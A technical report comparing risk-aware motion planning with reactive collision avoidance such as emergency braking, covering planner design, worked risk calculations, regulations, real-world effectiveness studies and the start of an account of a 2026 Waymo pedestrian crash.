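# Risk-Aware Motion Planning and How It Differs from Reactive Collision Avoidance

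## What a motion planner does, and the terms used here

In risk-aware motion planning, software estimates how likely a vehicle or robot's movement is to end in a collision, and how bad the collision would be, before choosing that movement. Reactive collision avoidance is simpler. The machine carries on until a measurement, such as the gap to the car in front, crosses a danger threshold, and then it brakes or swerves. Engineers have built both for cars, drones, mobile robots, aircraft and satellites, and often put both in the same machine. Most of the examples here are about cars.

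Motion planning is deciding how a machine should move over the next few seconds. For a self-driving car, it is one of several planning jobs. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which route planning finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning decides whether to follow, yield or change lane, and trajectory planning works out the short movement that carries out that decision. Collision risk matters mostly in trajectory planning, and "planner" here means the software that does that job. The vehicle it plans for is called the ego vehicle.

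### One planning cycle

A planner repeatedly runs a short loop, starting each pass from fresh sensor data, instead of planning the whole journey once and then driving it. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call the stages of this loop see, think and act.

The loop begins with perception software, which turns signals from cameras, radar or laser scanners into a description of the surroundings. The planner receives this description instead of the raw signals. *Planning component design*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, lists the planner's inputs: a map of the lanes, the car's own position, speed and acceleration, the state of the traffic lights, nearby objects, a set of obstacle points that give positions but no shapes or speeds, and a grid of the ground around the car. According to the interface tables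 in Autoware's *Planning*, blind spots in that grid are labelled "unknown".

A car needs to know where other road users will be over the next few seconds as well as where they are now, so the next component is a predictor. It forecasts each road user's future positions from their recent movements and the road layout. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the task in roughly these terms. The forecast can be a single line on the map, but an occupancy distribution is more useful for planning with risk. It gives the probability that a road user will be at each place at a given future time. Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, write it as p(x, y | t), where x and y are ground coordinates and t is time. For any given t, the probabilities over the whole plane add up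 to 1 because the road user must be somewhere on it.

The most common such distribution is the Gaussian, or bell curve. If a position has Gaussian uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in one direction, the true position lies within 0.5 metres of the best estimate along that direction about 68% of the time. The covariance is a table containing the squared standard deviation for each direction (0.25 square metres in this case) and a measure of how much the errors in different directions vary together. On a map, a Gaussian forecast looks like an ellipse that usually grows with time, because a cyclist's position, for example, is much less certain four seconds ahead than one second ahead.

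One ellipse poorly describes where a person at a kerb will be, because they may either wait or walk. Some predictors therefore produce several possible futures, and a planner can put a small bell curve around each and add the curves together. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, do this with a learned traffic model. Most planners plan around a fixed prediction, but theirs makes a new prediction for every movement the ego vehicle might try, because other drivers react to what it does.

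Once it has forecasts and a goal, the planner compares trajectories. A path is the line the car will follow. A trajectory also specifies when the car reaches each point, so two trajectories can follow the same path and differ only in where the car slows down. In Autoware, a trajectory usually lasts 10 seconds and has a point every 0.1 seconds, or about a hundred points, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. A planner's horizon is how far ahead in time it plans. *ASSCG* (2026), a study of language models in driving planners, gives a horizon of 8 seconds for nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark, and 4 seconds for the related NAVSIM benchmark. At 30 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in 8 seconds.

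The planner compares trajectories by giving each one a cost, a single number that adds up penalties for things the designers want to avoid, such as delay, hard braking or driving too near the lane edge. It can also reject a trajectory outright, for instance if it requires sharper steering than the car can manage. A planner can treat a collision as a cost or as a reason to reject the trajectory, and much of the difference between risk-aware planners is in how they do this.

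The controller turns the chosen trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. It runs faster than the planner because small errors from wind, slope or tyre grip build up quickly. In Gammelli and colleagues' drone example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the trajectory planner about 10 times and the flight controller about 200 times. Each part uses the latest output available rather than waiting for a new one, so the planner's information about its surroundings is always slightly out of date.

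Planners for road vehicles typically run 10 to 20 cycles a second. Some are faster. *ZeloS* (2025) reports that the research vehicle of that name at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology averaged 38 milliseconds per planning cycle and about 5 milliseconds per control cycle during a drive at the inauguration of the institute's president. Fewer than 0.3% of control cycles exceeded their 10-millisecond limit, and in those cases the vehicle reused the solution from the previous cycle.

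Some newer systems replace several of these steps with one neural network. Autoware now includes a learned planner that runs 10 times a second by default and outputs candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle along with forecasts for other road users. Gammelli and colleagues accept that such models blur the boundaries between the steps, but argue that the machine still has to perceive, decide and act.

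### Model predictive control

Most of the planners in later chapters use some form of model predictive control (MPC). The software plans the whole horizon, carries out only the first step, perhaps 0.1 seconds out of 8, and then plans again. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) summarizes the sequence as plan, act, measure and replan.

The "model" is a set of equations that turn the vehicle's present state and a control input into its next state. For a car the equations can be short. In the version Steppich and Gerdts use, the heading changes at a rate equal to the speed times the tangent of the steering angle, divided by the distance between the axles. With 2.7 metres between the axles, a car at 30 km/h and 5 degrees of steering turns by about 15 degrees a second. The planner applies the equations once per time step to find where any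 sequence of steering and speed commands would take the car by the end of the horizon. It then looks for the lowest-cost sequence that breaks none of the rules.

The planner works out 8 seconds of driving, but the car drives only about the first 1% of it before a new plan replaces the old one. The later part of the plan is there to get the first part right. Whether the car should ease off now depends on what it would otherwise have to do in three seconds, and the planner can only work that out by computing the trajectory that far ahead. By the next cycle, the car and other road users have moved, so the planner makes a new plan with its horizon shifted forward by one step. In a system with a separate controller, the planner hands over the full trajectory, and the controller follows it until the next one arrives.

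There are several ways to find the cheapest sequence. Many planners use a numerical optimiser, which starts from a guess and improves it by following the slope of the cost. Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, needs no slopes. As Mustafa and colleagues set it out, the program adds random changes to the previous plan to get a large number of control sequences, runs each through the vehicle model, and computes a total cost S for each. It then averages all the sequences, with a weight for each proportional to

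exp(−(S − S_min) / β)

where S_min is the lowest cost in the batch and β is a number that the designers choose. Take three sequences with costs of 10, 12 and 20, and set β to 2. The weights come out at about 73%, 27% and less than 1%, so the averaged plan follows the cheapest sequence closely, borrows something from the next and all but ignores the expensive one. With a smaller β the cheapest would dominate still more. The car applies the first command of the averaged plan, and the rest, moved along by one step, becomes the starting point for the next batch.

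### Collision probability, harm and risk

Planning research often uses "risk" to mean a combination of how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be, whereas in everyday speech a risky manoeuvre is one that may well go wrong.

Collision probability is the estimated chance that the ego vehicle touches something during a stated period. The period matters because small risks accumulate. A car with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision every 8 seconds would have about a 36% chance of a collision within an hour. The basic method is to add up how much of each occupancy distribution falls on the ground that the ego vehicle will cover at the same moment. Later sections give the formulas.

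Harm is the damage a collision would do if it happened. It depends on the impact speed, on who or what the car hits, and, if it hits another vehicle, on which parts of the two vehicles meet. The front of a car causes more injury when it hits another car's door than when it hits the bumper.

Risk combines the probability of a collision with the harm it would cause. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) defines risk as the product of the two. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define it as expected severity, the average severity of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If all possible collisions were equally severe, the two definitions would give the same result.

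Suppose that harm runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a death, and that a planner has two trajectories to choose from. On one of them the car squeezes past a parked car at walking pace, with a 10% chance of a scrape whose harm is 0.001. On the other it keeps its speed past a crossing, with a 0.1% chance of killing somebody. The scrape is a hundred times more likely. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, while the risk at the crossing is 0.001 × 1, or 0.001, which is ten times larger. Ranked by collision probability, the slow squeeze is the worse choice; ranked by risk, the crossing is. (These figures are only for illustration, and where to put a scrape on the same scale as a death is a question in its own right.)

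The same collision also carries a different risk for each person in it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collision between a car and a cyclist, in which the cyclist would suffer far more than the car's passengers. A planner that counts only harm to the car's occupants will therefore score a near pass quite differently from one that also counts harm to the cyclist.

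A trajectory has a risk at every time step, so a planner must also combine these values into a single number. Some planners take the highest value over the horizon. Others add the values up, giving less weight to later ones.

Terms vary across the field. Steppich and Gerdts, for example, define risk as the expected number of collisions along a trajectory, without accounting for harm. This report uses "collision probability" wherever an author uses "risk" to mean only that.

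### Where the two approaches enter the cycle

Reactive methods need only part of the loop. They reduce the present situation to a measurement and compare it with a threshold. A common measurement is time to collision, the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. If the value falls below the threshold, the vehicle brakes or steers away. This calculation includes a simple forecast, that both parties will keep their present speeds, but the method needs no occupancy distribution and does not compare alternative futures.

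Risk-aware planners use forecasts for each road user to calculate a collision probability or a risk for every candidate trajectory over the horizon. This score influences the choice of speed and path even when nothing is dangerous yet.

In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction among planners that build their paths from random samples. They call a planner reactive if it adapts its path using current observations alone, and active if it predicts how obstacles will move and uses the prediction to estimate collision risk. Their reactive planners still plan a path, so their term covers more than emergency braking.

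Autoware includes both approaches. Its automatic emergency braking is part of the control component, which runs after the planner. It uses raw obstacle points so that it can still act when the car has lost its position or its perception software has failed. The documentation calls it "the last safety layer". Several planning modules act earlier, including one that slows the car beside an obstacle near its path and another that slows it where a building or a large vehicle could hide someone. The second module is off by default.

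### The example street

The following scene will be used to compare methods. A car is driving along an ordinary street at 30 km/h and is about to pass a van stopped at the kerb, with one metre between their sides. The van blocks the sensors' view of the space just in front of it, and a hidden space like this is called an occlusion. A pedestrian may or may not be standing there, about to cross.

Researchers often test planners on scenes of this kind. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars at 0.84 metres a second, a slow walk, while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) is about how fast to approach a parked vehicle that could hide someone. At 0.84 metres a second, a pedestrian who steps out past the van's side needs about 1.2 seconds to reach the line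 of the car, and in that time the car travels 10 metres.

On this street, perception reports only a van and a patch of unknown ground. The predictor has no pedestrian to track, so any occupancy distribution for one must rest on assumptions about how often people stand in such places and how fast they walk. An emergency braking system cannot measure a gap or closing speed until somebody appears. Before then, the planner can still change the car's speed and its distance from the van.

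## How reactive collision avoidance works and what it can prevent

Automatic emergency braking is the reactive system most drivers have encountered, since almost all new cars have it. Mobile robots and aircraft use other reactive methods, some much more complex.

### Braking at a threshold

Many times a second, an emergency braking system checks the objects its camera or radar has detected, ignoring those outside the strip of road the car is about to cover. For each remaining object, it calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 metres a second), 25 metres from a van stopped in its lane, has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

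As this number falls, the system first warns the driver and then brakes. The minimum standard in many countries is UN Regulation 152, which has been in force since January 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. Its current text is reproduced in *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a consultation draft from Australia's Department of Infrastructure that would make such systems compulsory there for new models from November 2027. When a car is closing on another too fast for braking to prevent a crash, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts, unless the danger arises too suddenly for that. For a pedestrian, the warning may come as late as the start of braking. The system must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², which means slowing by 5 metres per second every second. The driver can override it at any time, for example by steering or flooring the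 accelerator.

The regulation also caps the speed at which a car may hit a test target. A car travelling at 40 km/h must not hit a pedestrian target crossing in front of it. From 50 km/h it may hit the target at up to 25 km/h, and from 60 km/h at up to 35 km/h. These caps allow very late braking. A car that brakes at 9 m/s², the figure in the regulation's definition of a dry road, could meet all of them by reaching full braking at a time to collision of about 0.65 seconds.

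Time to collision misses some dangers. If a car is 5 metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 100 km/h, their closing speed is zero, so there is no finite time to collision, but the car will crash if the lorry brakes hard. Designers add other checks, such as the deceleration needed to stop within the gap, or a safe-distance rule based on how hard both vehicles can brake.

### The sum on the example street

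On the street with the parked van, the car is travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s). Suppose it reaches full braking 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian appears and then decelerates at 8 m/s². It covers 8.33 × 0.5 = 4.2 metres before it starts to slow and 8.33² / (2 × 8) = 4.3 metres while braking, so it needs 8.5 metres to stop.

Now somebody runs out from behind the van 6 metres ahead of the bumper. At 2 metres a second, the runner crosses the one-metre gap beside the van in half a second, and so is in the car's path when it arrives. After the delay, the car is 1.8 metres away. It hits the runner at √(8.33² − 2 × 8 × 1.83) = 6.3 metres a second, or about 23 km/h. Stopping in time would have taken a deceleration of 19 m/s², roughly double what tyres can manage on a dry road.

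Braking still helps, because the car hits the pedestrian with 42% less energy than at 30 km/h. With a delay of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5, the car would stop almost exactly where the pedestrian is. If the pedestrian appears 4 metres ahead, though, even a system with no delay could not prevent the collision, because braking alone takes 4.3 metres.

Under the UN table, a car travelling at 30 km/h should not hit a pedestrian. But the table applies only when the pedestrian is in full view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h, in good light on a flat, dry road. Here the van hides the pedestrian, so the first condition is not met. The system must still work in worse conditions, but the limits on impact speed no longer apply.

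### Why the threshold comes late

Reactive systems brake late, even though earlier braking would prevent more crashes, mainly because ordinary driving keeps producing measurements that look like the start of a crash. A driver who means to steer round a parked van may wait until it is 17 metres away before pulling out. The time to collision is then 2 seconds, the same as it would be if the driver were looking at a phone.

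A rough calculation shows how long the two cases stay indistinguishable. To clear an obstacle, a car has to move about 2 metres sideways, which takes about 0.76 seconds at any speed in a hard swerve with a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s². The time needed for braking grows with speed. To avoid a stationary car by braking at 9 m/s², a driver must start at a time to collision of 0.93 seconds from 60 km/h and 1.54 seconds from 100 km/h. At 100 km/h, an attentive driver can therefore still steer clear for nearly 0.8 seconds after it is too late to stop. A system that brakes in that period will sometimes brake for people who were about to change lanes. Below about 50 km/h, the system can wait until a swerve is no longer possible and still stop the car, which is consistent with the UN table's requirement of no contact at up to about 40 km/h.

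Real emergencies are also rare. If a driver passes 10,000 objects a year and has one real emergency every ten years, a system that wrongly brakes for one object in 10,000 will make ten false stops for every one that was needed. Each false stop could cause a rear-end crash, and drivers who have had a few may turn the system off. The introduction to the UN regulation warns against false braking frequent enough to make drivers do this, and manufacturers must show that they have designed against it.

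*Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint over cars that stopped without warning, and that the French transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. In January 2026, the UN working group on automated vehicles put the reliability of emergency braking and a French workshop on the subject on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems*. However, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

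### Choosing a safe velocity

A robot in a crowded corridor might never reach its destination if it stopped whenever someone was near. Several reactive methods therefore choose a new velocity at every step. These include the dynamic window, velocity obstacles, and potential fields, which steer a robot by virtual forces of attraction and repulsion.

Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun published the dynamic window approach in 1997. The program considers pairs of forward speed and turning rate, each of which would carry the robot along a circular arc. It discards the pairs that the motors could not reach in the next fraction of a second, and those that remain make up the dynamic window. Then it discards any pair that would leave the robot unable to stop before the nearest obstacle on its arc. If the free distance is d and the braking deceleration is a, the forward speed can be at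 most

√(2 × d × a)

With 1 metre free and braking of 0.5 m/s², the speed limit is 1 metre a second. The program scores the surviving pairs on how well they point towards the goal, how much clearance they leave and how fast they are. The robot carries out the best one until the next step. The inventors' robot, RHINO, reached 95 centimetres a second among people with this method, although the calculation treats every obstacle as standing still.

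The velocity obstacle method, which Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller set out in 1998, accounts for the obstacle's movement. The program shrinks the robot to a point and enlarges the obstacle by the robot's radius, which simplifies the geometry without changing when they touch. Suppose a person is 10 metres ahead, walking left at 1 metre a second, and the enlarged disc around them has a radius of 1 metre. From the robot's position, the disc fills a cone about 6 degrees either side of straight ahead. The robot will hit the person if its velocity minus the person's velocity points into that cone. Driving straight ahead at 1 metre a second is safe, because the difference points 45 degrees to the right. If the robot also drifts left at 1 metre a second, the sideways movements cancel and it reaches the disc after 9 seconds. The velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities that lead to a collision,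 and the robot picks the velocity outside it that is closest to its preferred velocity.

This method makes a crude forecast that everyone will keep moving in a straight line. When a person stops or turns, the forecast is wrong, and the robot relies on the next update to correct it. The method also fails when two robots use it to avoid each other, because both swerve, find the danger gone, and swerve back. In 2008, Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha addressed this problem by having each robot make half of the correction.

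### Last-moment logic in aircraft

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that instructs the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It triggers when a variant of time to collision (distance divided by closing rate) falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. Engineers wrote the rules for what TCAS does next by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and their partners had a computer work out the rules in advance.

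They describe an encounter by a few quantities: the difference in height, each aircraft's rate of climb, the time left before the two are horizontally close, and any advice already given. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each change over the next second, since the pilots may respond slowly or not at all, and the other aircraft may also change height. The designers attach a large cost to a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small costs to each alert and each reversal of earlier advice. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using

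J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

J is the expected total cost of giving advice a in situation s. C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The last term is the cost of the best advice in that next situation. The aircraft carries the finished table and looks up the advice with the lowest expected cost every second.

The penalties assigned to collisions and alerts determine how early the system issues an alert. If, for example, a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01, an alert is worthwhile once it would lower the collision probability by more than about one percentage point. A smaller alert penalty would make alerts earlier and more frequent.

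ACAS X is a reactive system, although it uses a probabilistic forecast and an explicit trade-off between safety and nuisance alerts, as a risk-aware planner might. The flight plan, the crew and air traffic control determine the aircraft's route, speed and height, and ACAS X has no influence on them until an alert becomes worthwhile. The use of probability therefore does not distinguish risk-aware planning from reactive collision avoidance.

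Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, waits even longer before intervening. It continuously computes one escape manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and compares the path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only when that path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground. This lets pilots fly low on purpose, but still recovers the aircraft if a pilot loses consciousness. The air force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Terrain is unusually easy to avoid because it is already mapped and does not suddenly emerge from behind other objects.

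### What reactive methods do well

Reactive methods need very little prediction, so a bad forecast of where a cyclist will be in five seconds cannot mislead emergency braking. In Autoware, emergency braking also keeps working when the perception software has failed. Reactive methods are also comparatively easy to test. An engineer can drive a car at a soft dummy at 40 km/h and measure whether it hits the dummy, but it is harder to judge whether a car chose the right speed for a street on which nothing happened. Because the system intervenes only when a collision is close, the driver or planner stays in control throughout nearly every journey.

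### What emergency braking prevents on real roads

The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million cars from nine manufacturers, model years 2015 to 2023, and matches them with police crash reports from 16 states.

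The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the one in front, but should make little difference to how often it is hit from behind. Crashes in which a car is hit from behind therefore serve as a measure of its exposure to traffic. If cars without the system had 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with it were hit from behind 100 times but hit the car in front only 51 times, the estimated reduction in crashes into the car in front would be 49%. The actual analysis also adjusts for factors such as driver age, weather and speed limit.

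| Crash type | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the car in front, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Same, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Same, fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, possible injury or worse | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Same, fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

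The first three rows are strong evidence that a late threshold can prevent many crashes. The benefit for all such crashes was also greater in newer cars, rising from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that another PARTS analysis, based on the mileage of individual vehicles, found a 50% reduction. The result therefore does not depend on the exposure method.

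Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the 49% reduction includes crashes that drivers avoided themselves after hearing the warning. The analysts knew which systems the factory had installed but not whether they were switched on, so the results probably understate the technology's effect slightly. They suggest that high speeds and impaired drivers may explain the smaller reduction in fatal and serious crashes.

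The benefit is much smaller and less certain for people outside cars. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes an earlier study that found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes with pedestrian braking. The PARTS estimate for injury crashes is less than a third of that 30%, and differences in severity cannot account for the gap. IIHS found no benefit at night on roads without streetlights. An account from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia adds that the odds of a pedestrian crash were about a third lower on roads with limits up to 35 mph, but no lower at 50 mph or above.

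Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that recent systems also failed in track tests by the motoring association AAA, where they did not detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark. At junctions, the difficulty is instead that another vehicle may not be in the way until it turns, and by then there may be little distance left. In AAA tests of four 2026 models, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, emergency braking prevented the collisions in the standard junction scenarios, but three of the cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

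PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looked for the conditions in which cars with these systems still crash. Among 495,253 crashes into the car in front, cars with emergency braking were over-represented where the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was wintry. For pedestrian braking, pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users aged 15 to 19 stood out. The study shows where to look for weaknesses but does not measure how well the systems work there. Still, one would expect curves and ice to cause problems, because emergency braking has to judge which objects lie in the car's path and then stop in the shortest possible distance.

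### The American rule

The United States has a much more demanding standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 with a deadline of September 1, 2029. Amendments published in the Federal Register that November, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected, among other things, the test in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, which resembles the scene with the van. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration left manufacturers unsure when the rule would take effect, or in what form.

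On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 1, 2031 for large manufacturers and a year later for small ones. The deadline remains 2029 until the agency issues a final rule, and the public has 60 days from publication to comment, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound settled. NHTSA's reason is that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light.

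The standard requires systems to act at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian, the limit is 45 mph, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). To avoid contact at such speeds, a car must brake well before a driver would have run out of room to steer. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted by Perez, calls the proposed delay unnecessary and says it puts road users at further risk.

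## Why managing risk in the plan is argued to be different

On the example street, emergency braking slowed the car from 30 to 23 km/h before it hit the runner. Supporters of risk-aware planning accept that calculation but question why the car was doing 30 km/h beside a van that could hide somebody. They think the software should have responded to that risk several seconds earlier. Their argument combines several claims that need to be tested separately, because some of them would justify better emergency braking just as well as a different kind of planner.

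### Early action leaves more options

A car travelling at 30 km/h can stop within 25 metres by braking at a steady 1.4 m/s², as it would for a traffic light. Stopping within 10 metres takes 3.5 m/s², and within 5 metres 6.9 m/s². Steering also gets harder as the distance shrinks. Moving half a metre further from the van at a comfortable sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², then straightening up, takes about 1.4 seconds and 12 metres of road. That extra half metre gives the car another quarter of a second before a runner reaches its path. Twelve metres before the van, the car can slow down, move over or do some of both. Once the runner is 6 metres ahead, the car can only brake hard or swerve.

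A machine is in an inevitable collision state when every manoeuvre still open to it ends in a collision. A plan can avoid collisions over its whole horizon and still end in such a state, so *Safety Assessment for Motion Planning in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments* (Althoff, 2013) develops ways to check what lies beyond the horizon.

Althoff also calculated how much a robot lowers its collision probability by keeping a choice open. The usual method uses the collision probability of the single safest route. Althoff instead uses that of the best policy, a rule that picks the route according to what the robot learns on the way. Suppose a corridor forks, and each branch has an independent 10% chance of containing somebody the robot could not avoid once inside. If the robot must commit to a branch before setting out, its collision probability is 10%. If it can look into both branches at the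 fork, its collision probability is 1%, the chance that both are occupied. So a planner that scores each trajectory as if the car had to follow it blindly for 8 seconds will overstate the risk, because the car will plan again a tenth of a second later.

The claim is sound, but it does not separate planners from reactive systems, because an emergency brake with a threshold of 4 seconds would also act early. Its designers choose a later threshold because of false alarms, which have worse consequences for an emergency brake than for a planner. A needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash, whereas a planner that needlessly slows from 30 to 20 km/h delays the passengers by a second or two. A planner can act on weak evidence because it can respond mildly, while a system that can only brake hard has to wait for strong evidence.

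### Hazards that may not exist

Time to collision is undefined for a child who may or may not be standing behind the van, so raising the braking threshold from 2 seconds to 20 makes no difference. It is also undefined for a child in plain view on the kerb, who is outside the strip of road the car will cover, so emergency braking ignores them until they step out. A predictor might estimate a 2% chance that the child will step out in the next three seconds, and a planner can use that estimate right away.

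A good counterargument is that a reactive method could treat every unseen space as occupied and limit the car to a speed from which it could stop in time. The dynamic window method already limits speed this way for obstacles the robot can see, and the rule needs no probabilities.

A car that strictly refused every possible collision could never drive past a parked van. Suppose a runner appears at the van's front corner, reaches the car's path half a second later, just as the car's brakes take hold, and freezes there. If the bumper is already past that point, the front of the car cannot hit the runner, though the runner may still run into its side. If the bumper is further away than the braking distance, the car stops in time. At any distance in between, the car hits the runner head-on. This stretch of road is v²/(2a) long for a speed v and a deceleration a, which comes to 4.3 metres at 30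 km/h, 1.9 metres at 20 km/h and half a metre at 10 km/h. It shrinks to zero only when the car is at a standstill.

Designers can relax the rule by assuming that hidden people only walk, or that they never come out right in front of a car. These assumptions are judgements about what is likely, even if the software contains no probabilities.

### A small delay for a large cut in risk

At 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), the car travels 2.8 metres before its brakes take hold and 1.9 metres while braking, or 4.7 metres in all. It stops 1.3 metres short of the runner, whom it would have hit at 23 km/h had it been travelling at the higher speed. Driving 20 metres past the van takes 3.6 seconds instead of 2.4, and slowing and speeding up gently, at 1.5 m/s², adds about another 0.6 seconds.

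A planner can weigh these against each other if its designers express the harm in seconds of delay. Ignoring the gentle speed changes, slowing is worthwhile when

p × H > 1.2 seconds

where p is the probability that somebody runs out at the point where the lower speed prevents the impact, and H is the harm of that impact. If the designers count hitting a pedestrian at 23 km/h as equal to 10 hours of delay, H is 36,000 seconds, and the car should slow whenever p is above 1 in 30,000. At 100 hours, the threshold is 1 in 300,000. On an empty industrial road at night, p may well be lower than either figure, but outside a school at the start of the day it is hard to believe that it is.

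The 6-metre case overstates the benefit of slowing down, though. A fairer comparison assumes that the runner is equally likely to set off at any moment as the car approaches. The car takes 0.52 seconds to drive through the dangerous stretch at 30 km/h and 0.35 seconds at 20 km/h, so slowing reduces the chance of a head-on impact by a third. The remaining impacts have 44% as much energy on average, so the expected impact energy, which in this model varies with the cube of the speed, falls by 70%.

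| Speed past the van | Distance needed to stop | Runner appears 6 m ahead | Expected impact energy, relative to 30 km/h | Delay over 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | Hit at 23 km/h | 100% | None |
| 25 km/h | 6.5 m | Hit at 10 km/h | 58% | 0.5 s |
| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | No contact | 30% | 1.2 s |
| 15 km/h | 3.2 m | No contact | 13% | 2.4 s |

Slowing from 30 to 25 km/h cuts the expected collision energy by 42 percentage points and adds half a second of travel time. Slowing from 20 to 15 km/h cuts it by only 17 points and adds 1.2 seconds. The best speed is therefore usually an intermediate one, which gives a planner that can choose any speed an advantage over a system that either brakes fully or does nothing.

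The weak point is p, which the planner must guess from the type of street and the time of day. How much a bad guess matters depends on the decision. For a yes-or-no choice near the threshold, a small error can tip the answer. For a continuous choice of speed, the errors do less damage. If the planner minimises the delay L / v over a distance L plus an expected harm p × c × v³, where c converts energy into seconds, the best speed is

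v = (L / (3 × c × p))^¼

Because of the fourth root, a planner that should drive at 30 km/h would pick about 25 km/h if its estimate of p were twice the true value. An estimate ten times too high would bring it down to about 17 km/h. (Impact energy is only a rough stand-in for injury, so these figures show the shape of the trade rather than real speeds.)

### Ordinary driving already shares out risk

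When a car passes a cyclist while a lorry comes the other way, moving 20 centimetres towards the lorry slightly lowers the risk to the cyclist and slightly raises the risk to the people in the car. The car's position determines who bears the risk, even though no measurement crosses a danger threshold and nearly every such pass ends without incident.

All driving divides risk among road users. A system that acts only when a crash is close has no influence over that division, so the driver or the lane-keeping software makes it, perhaps without considering it. A planner that calculates the division may still divide risk badly, for example by counting only the risk to its own passengers. The argument therefore supports making the division explicit but does not establish what a fair division would be.

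### The Santa Monica crash

A crash in California on January 23, 2026 closely resembled the scene with the van. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 8:30 in the morning, a driverless Jaguar taxi belonging to Waymo, an Alphabet company, dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and ran across the street through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was doing 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front-right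 headlight.

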